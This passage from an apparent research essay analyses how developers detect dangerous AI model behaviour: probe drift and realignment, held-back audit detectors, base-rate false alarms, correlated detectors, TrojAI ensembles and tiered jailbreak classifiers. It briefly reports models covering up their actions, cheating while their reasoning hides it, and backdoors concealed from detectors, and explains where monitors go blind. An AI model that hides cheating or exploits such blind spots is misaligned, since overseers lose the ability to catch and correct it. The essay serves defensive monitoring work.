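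Even when a detector is kept out of the reward, discarding the models it flags still selects for dangerous models that it misses. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a dangerous model, and a detector catches 90% of these with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model, the dangerous share falls from 50% to about 9%, but running the detector again would not reveal any of the dangerous models that remain.

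### Holding detectors back for audit

A developer can deal with this by reserving some detectors for a final check. If a second detector also catches 90% of dangerous models, and its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, it would cut the dangerous share in the example from 9% to about 1%. If it misses the same models as the first, it would catch none of the dangerous models that remain. A probe trained on the same examples at the same layer as the original would probably miss nearly all the same models.

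Duan's results suggest that developers should reserve examples for the final audit instead of a finished probe. A probe left unused through months of training is likely to become less accurate as the model changes, but the developer can use the reserved examples to fit a new one to the final model. Confirmed examples of danger are scarce, and any reserved for the audit can't be used in the everyday signature detector. Reserving data is easier for anomaly detectors because they need only trusted inputs, which are much easier to collect.

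A held-back detector also can't protect users between audits, and it becomes less independent each time the developer acts on its results. TrojAI's organisers kept a separate holdout set of models for a similar reason.

### Refitting after each training stage

The natural remedy for drift is to refit the probe by training a new one on labelled examples from the updated model. Duan also tested realignment, which needs no labels. It keeps the old probe and fits a map between the old and updated models' activations, much like Sadeghi and Becker's method for moving probes between models.

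This method repaired all 111 probes that needed repair in a set of 216 cases. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. That standard was lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

The repair may be less reliable after longer training. Another study, cited in the paper on operating-point failure, followed probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the damage appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment without labels repaired much of it, but the realigned probe's performance sometimes levelled off below that of a newly fitted probe, and was sometimes worse than that of the old probe left unchanged.

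Realignment can also fail when something other than drift causes the shift. In the toy case, safe inputs lie around (1, 1), the known danger lies around (3, 1), and the probe flags any point whose first coordinate is above 2. If drift from ordinary training adds 4 to every first coordinate, the probe flags nearly everything. Realignment fixes this by measuring the shift on ordinary texts and subtracting it.

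Now suppose training pressure moves only the dangerous inputs, from (3, 1) to (1, 5). The ordinary texts haven't moved, so realignment has nothing to correct, and the probe still misses the dangerous inputs. A developer with labelled examples from the new model could fit a new direction, (0, 4), and detect them again. New labels are therefore worth collecting after any training stage that might have put pressure on the detector, while realignment may be enough after routine fine-tuning.

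Rechecking a whole library of probes after every model update could take a lot of work. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. Developers can use the predictions to decide which probes to recheck first, but a probe predicted to keep working may still have failed.

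An anomaly detector is easier to refit, but if the latest training taught the model to misbehave on some of the trusted inputs, the refitted detector will accept that misbehaviour. Comparing the updated model with its earlier version, as WeightWatch does, avoids treating the change as normal, but the developer then has to sort through many harmless changes.

### Reading different signals

The anomaly detector in the toy case would still catch the danger at (1, 5), because its squared distance from the safe mean is 16, well above the threshold of 9.2. The pressure moved the danger in a direction that affects the anomaly detector's score but not the signature's. This is a reason to combine detectors that use different data, such as activations, weights, written reasoning and the model's actions. An attacker then has to evade all of them at once, and training pressure on one may leave the others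 intact.

Google's accidental penalty gives some support for this. The model's reasoning became a poor guide to its cheating, but Google could still see that the cheating had increased by examining the solutions. Keenan and colleagues' concealed backdoor also supports this, since functional attribution caught it while Mahalanobis distance mostly missed it.

Adding signals can require much more computation or labelling. Functional attribution is far slower than activation-based detectors, and because it needs a trusted set, it mainly strengthens the anomaly approach. For signature detectors, a new signal usually means collecting and labelling examples in another form. Combining signals also helps less if the developer puts every detector into the reward, because training then optimizes against all of them at once. Different methods may still fail on the same inputs. Keenan and colleagues describe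 their signal as independent of activation-based methods, but leave measuring the degree of independence to future work.

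## False alarms, rare dangers and combining detectors

The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how rare the danger is and how often both detectors make the same mistakes. When the danger is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, 10 of them dangerous, and a detector that catches 90% of dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch nine dangerous transcripts but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would have to read about 1,100 flagged transcripts for each dangerous one they found.

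In general, if π is the share of cases that are dangerous, t the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When dangerous transcripts are very rare (π is tiny), the false-positive rate f matters far more than the catch rate t. Raising the catch rate to 100% would find one more dangerous transcript and leave all the false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to 100.

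*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 harmless events produces 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. At that false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%.

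Reviewers may also stop trusting a detector that raises many false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Published results for anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the example network. The best signature detector came close to the requirement, as did some detectors that monitored the system calls of individual programs. But the signature detectors caught a much smaller share of previously unseen attacks.

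Some dangers in AI models are rarer than those intrusions. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. The true rate may be higher, since the monitoring could have missed some.

Research tests usually include a far higher share of dangerous models than this. About half the models in a typical TrojAI round had a backdoor. If a detector caught 90% of the backdoored models in such a test and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be real. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

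If 10 cases in a million are dangerous, the false-positive rate has to be about nine in a million for half of all alarms to be real. A developer would need to run the detector on roughly 330,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the developer tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking jailbreaks. These classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A detector with a low average rate can therefore still be unusable for one group of users.

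### False alarms in a library

A signature library multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm, even if each test is much stricter than Anthropic's 99th-percentile threshold. With 200 independent tests at a false-positive rate of 0.1% each, the share of harmless cases that set off at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In a million transcripts, that is about 180,000 false alarms.

To keep the whole library's false-positive rate at 0.1%, the developer would have to lower each test's rate to about one in 200,000, and each test would then miss more dangerous cases. Suppose a test's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the mean for dangerous cases four standard deviations above the mean for harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Lowering this test's false-positive rate from 0.1% to one in 200,000 reduces the share of dangerous cases it catches from 82% to 34%.

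Even a new test that works well either adds false alarms or forces the developer to tighten the thresholds of the other tests. The developer can reduce this drawback by removing tests for mechanisms that no longer occur, or by giving looser thresholds to the tests for the worst dangers.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Requiring two detectors to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose a second detector, also with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate, checks the transcripts that the first one flagged. If their errors are independent, it keeps about eight of the nine dangerous transcripts and only 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by t/f, which is 90 here. The odds start at 1 to 100,000, rise to about 1 to 1,100 after the first alarm, and reach about 1 to 12 after the second.

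In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes as each other. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated security testing, gives a two-stage example in which the share of alarms that are real rises from 14% to 57%. But it warns that two prompts to models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the pair acts like a single, slower detector.

The loss can be large even when the overlap is small. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms, the share of harmless cases that both flag is

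f² + ρf(1 − f)

The table shows the results for a million transcripts with 10 dangerous ones, assuming the same correlation among harmless and dangerous cases.

| Correlation | False alarms, both must flag | Dangers caught, both must flag | False alarms, either is enough | Dangers caught, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.1 | 19,900 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 8.2 | 18,910 | 9.8 |
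| 0.5 | 5,050 | 8.6 | 14,950 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.0 | 10,000 | 9.0 |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between its stages, the two-stage check raises about eleven times as many false alarms as it would if they were independent. In a library of 200 tests, correlation instead reduces the overall false alarm rate, from 18% if the tests are independent to 0.1% if they all flag the same harmless cases. But tests that agree so closely would probably catch the same dangers too, so the developer would gain little from having 200 of them.

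AUROC is calculated for one detector at a time, so it can't show whether two detectors share their errors. It also barely reflects performance at strict thresholds, as the toy case showed. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false-positive rate, and the part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the total.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one ranks 90% of dangerous cases above every harmless case and ranks the other 10% at random among the harmless cases. Its AUROC is 0.95, and it can catch 90% of dangerous cases with no false alarms. A second detector ranks 5% of harmless cases above every dangerous case and the rest below. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches no dangerous cases.

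McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues reported a less extreme case in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Their best probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language-model classifier in the study caught 55%.

### What happened when teams combined their detectors

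TrojAI is a good source of evidence on combining detectors because several teams built theirs separately. The programme's testers took the better detectors from the first nine rounds and trained a classifier to combine their scores. They used both a penalised linear regression, which drops the least useful detectors, and a support vector machine, which is more flexible.

At least one combination of detectors beat every individual detector on the test models in all nine rounds, but on the separate holdout models this happened in only five rounds. Reese and colleagues report that the combinations' cross-entropy changed by an average of 51% to 60% between the two sets of models, compared with 14% for the best individual detectors.

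They suspect overfitting, made worse by the detectors' similarity. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. Correlation doesn't measure shared errors directly, since two perfect detectors would also agree. But in most rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models, so a majority vote would not have removed those false alarms.

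The testers re-examined two rounds with random forests, which average the outputs of many small decision trees. The table gives cross-entropy on the holdout models, where lower is better.

| Method | Round 3 (images) | Round 6 (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Penalised linear regression | 0.171 | 0.343 |
| Support vector machine | 0.232 | 0.337 |
| Random forest, best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
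| Random forest, all teams | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Random forest, selected detectors | 0.149 | 0.218 |

In both rounds, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors. Combining a few varied detectors worked nearly as well as combining all of them. The testers grouped detectors that ranked the models similarly, took the best from each group, and removed any that added little. This left five of the 17 detectors in round 3 and four of the seven in round 6.

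Results also depended on how the detectors were combined. In round 6, two methods did worse than the best individual detector, while the random forest did much better. A developer with few confirmed dangers would struggle to tell in advance which method to trust. The cross-entropy scores don't show how many false alarms a combination would avoid at a strict threshold.

### Cheap screens and costly checks

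Running detectors in tiers saves money and reviewers' time. A cheap screen examines every case, and a slower, more accurate detector checks only the cases the screen flags. Many false alarms from the screen are acceptable because each one uses a little computing time instead of blocking a user or taking an hour of human work.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to guard against jailbreaks. In an early version, the screen used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the screen accounted for 77% of that.

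The researchers then replaced the screen with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute, and combined a probe with a language-model classifier in the second stage. The final system used less than a fortieth of the compute of their earlier single classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the previous generation of classifiers refused 0.38%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions, so the lower flag rate doesn't seem to come just from a looser threshold.

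The probe and the classifier worked better together than alone because their errors differed. McKenzie and colleagues found the same for high-stakes conversations, where adding a small language model to the probe improved the results even when that model was worse than the probe by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar system, in which a probe passes its uncertain cases to a language model. This cost about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every case.

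Which cases the screen should forward depends on the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues forwarded the conversations with probe scores nearest the median, which made sense because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. If only 10 cases in a million are dangerous, those near the median are almost certainly harmless, so a developer should forward the highest-scoring ones.

A tiered system also can't catch attacks that its first screen misses. If the activation monitor that Keenan and colleagues suggest running before functional attribution caught only 20% of attacks, the whole system would catch at most 20%. Lowering the monitor's threshold would catch more attacks but take more computing time. On a single chip, functional attribution would take 33 hours if the monitor flagged 1% of a million inputs, and 14 days if it flagged 10%.

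In September 2026, Anthropic reported a tiered search of stored transcripts. Claude had been involved in four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which it was told it had no internet access but was connected by mistake. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This result is encouraging but statistically weak, because a search that missed almost half of such incidents would still find all four about 7% to 8% of the time.

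### Turning anomalies into signatures

The two approaches can also work in sequence, with each anomaly that turns out to be dangerous becoming a new signature. Axelsson notes that researchers had proposed combining them for intrusion detection as early as 1988. For an AI model, the process could work as follows:

1. An anomaly detector flags cases that no signature explains.
2. The developer groups similar alarms, so that one investigation can cover many of them.
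3. Investigators examine a few cases from each group and try to identify the mechanism.
4. If the mechanism is harmless, they add examples of it to the trusted set. If it is dangerous, they collect or generate more examples and fit a signature.
5. They test the signature, set its threshold and add it to the library.
6. They run it on stored records to look for earlier cases.

Some evidence suggests that the grouping in step 2 is possible. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors, each with its own trigger and response. When they compared how the losses for different inputs changed together, the two backdoors formed clusters separate from each other and from normal inputs. Natural mechanisms may overlap more than these deliberately trained ones.

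Step 4 may not need many examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved probes trained on synthetic conversations by adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. But 16 of these were positive examples of an easily labelled concept, and a developer may have only one or two confirmed cases of a new danger. Those cases will also tend to be the most anomalous, so the resulting signature may miss subtler instances. It is worse if investigators wrongly approve a dangerous mechanism, because this trains the anomaly detector to ignore it.

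The main limit is reviewers' time. Ten people who each check 30 alarms a day can handle 300, so if the model processes a million inputs a day, the anomaly detector's false-positive rate can't exceed 0.03%. Explaining a mechanism takes much longer than checking an alarm. If users and model updates introduce five new kinds of anomaly a week and the team can explain three, the backlog grows by about 100 a year.

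The rate of new dangerous mechanisms determines how much protection the process can give. The average number without a signature is

new mechanisms per month × months needed to find and explain each one

If two new mechanisms appear each month and each takes three months to develop a signature for, about six have no signature at any time. Halving the development time reduces this to three. A larger library of old signatures reduces the gap only if the new mechanisms resemble the old ones.

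### Dividing effort between the two

Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds c/C, where c is the cost of a review and C is the cost of a miss. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) models a system that drafts replies to customers, where reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42 and missing a bad one costs $50. An alarm in that system is worth reviewing if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.84%.

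A single monitor based on sparse autoencoder features was the cheapest choice when 2% of drafts contained errors. At 20%, it was cheaper to flag a draft if either that monitor or a simple hand-written check raised an alarm.

The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing effort between signatures and anomaly detection. Suppose a developer expects D dangerous cases, and known mechanisms account for a share p of them. The signature library catches a share s of the known dangers and raises A alarms. The anomaly detector catches a share a of the unknown ones and raises B alarms. Then

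net value of signatures = pDsC − Ac

net value of anomaly detection = (1 − p)DaC − Bc

The developer should run each detector whose net value is positive. If there aren't enough reviewers to check every alarm, they should start with the ones most likely to be real.

The two sets of numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. In both, the library catches 80% of known dangers and raises 100 false alarms per million cases, while the anomaly detector catches 40% of unknown dangers and raises 10,000.

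| | Illustration 1: mostly known, cheap to miss | Illustration 2: mostly unknown, costly to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases per million | 100 | 10 |
| Share from known mechanisms | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of a miss | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of a review | $5 | $50 |
| Dangers caught by signatures | 76 | 1.6 |
| Net value of signatures | $75,000 | $1.6 million |
| Dangers caught by anomaly detection | 2 | 3.2 |
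| Net value of anomaly detection | −$48,000 | $2.7 million |

In the first illustration, the developer should spend everything on signatures. Anomaly detection would lose money even if every danger were unknown, because catching 40 dangers would save $40,000 and the reviews would cost $50,000. In the second illustration, both detectors are worthwhile. Reviewers should start with the signature alarms, since one in 64 is real, compared with one in about 3,100 for the anomaly detector, though they would still spend 99% of their time on anomaly alarms.

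Few people would stay alert through 3,100 alarms for each real one. If reviewers recognised only half of the real dangers among the anomalies, the net value would fall from $2.7 million to $1.1 million. An automated second check, like Anthropic's filter for flagged transcripts, could reduce the number of alarms people have to review.

The rule leaves out the future value of a new signature, and that value favours anomaly detection when a danger is likely to recur. The share p is also hard to estimate. A developer who counts only the dangers it has found will probably set p too high, because signatures detect the known kinds. A retrospective test of the library gives a better estimate, but only for dangers that somebody eventually discovers.

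The developer may not need to know exactly how much of the danger comes from unknown mechanisms. In the second illustration, anomaly detection is worth using if their share is at least 12.5%. That share can also rise as the library improves, because attackers who know which mechanisms it covers will use others.
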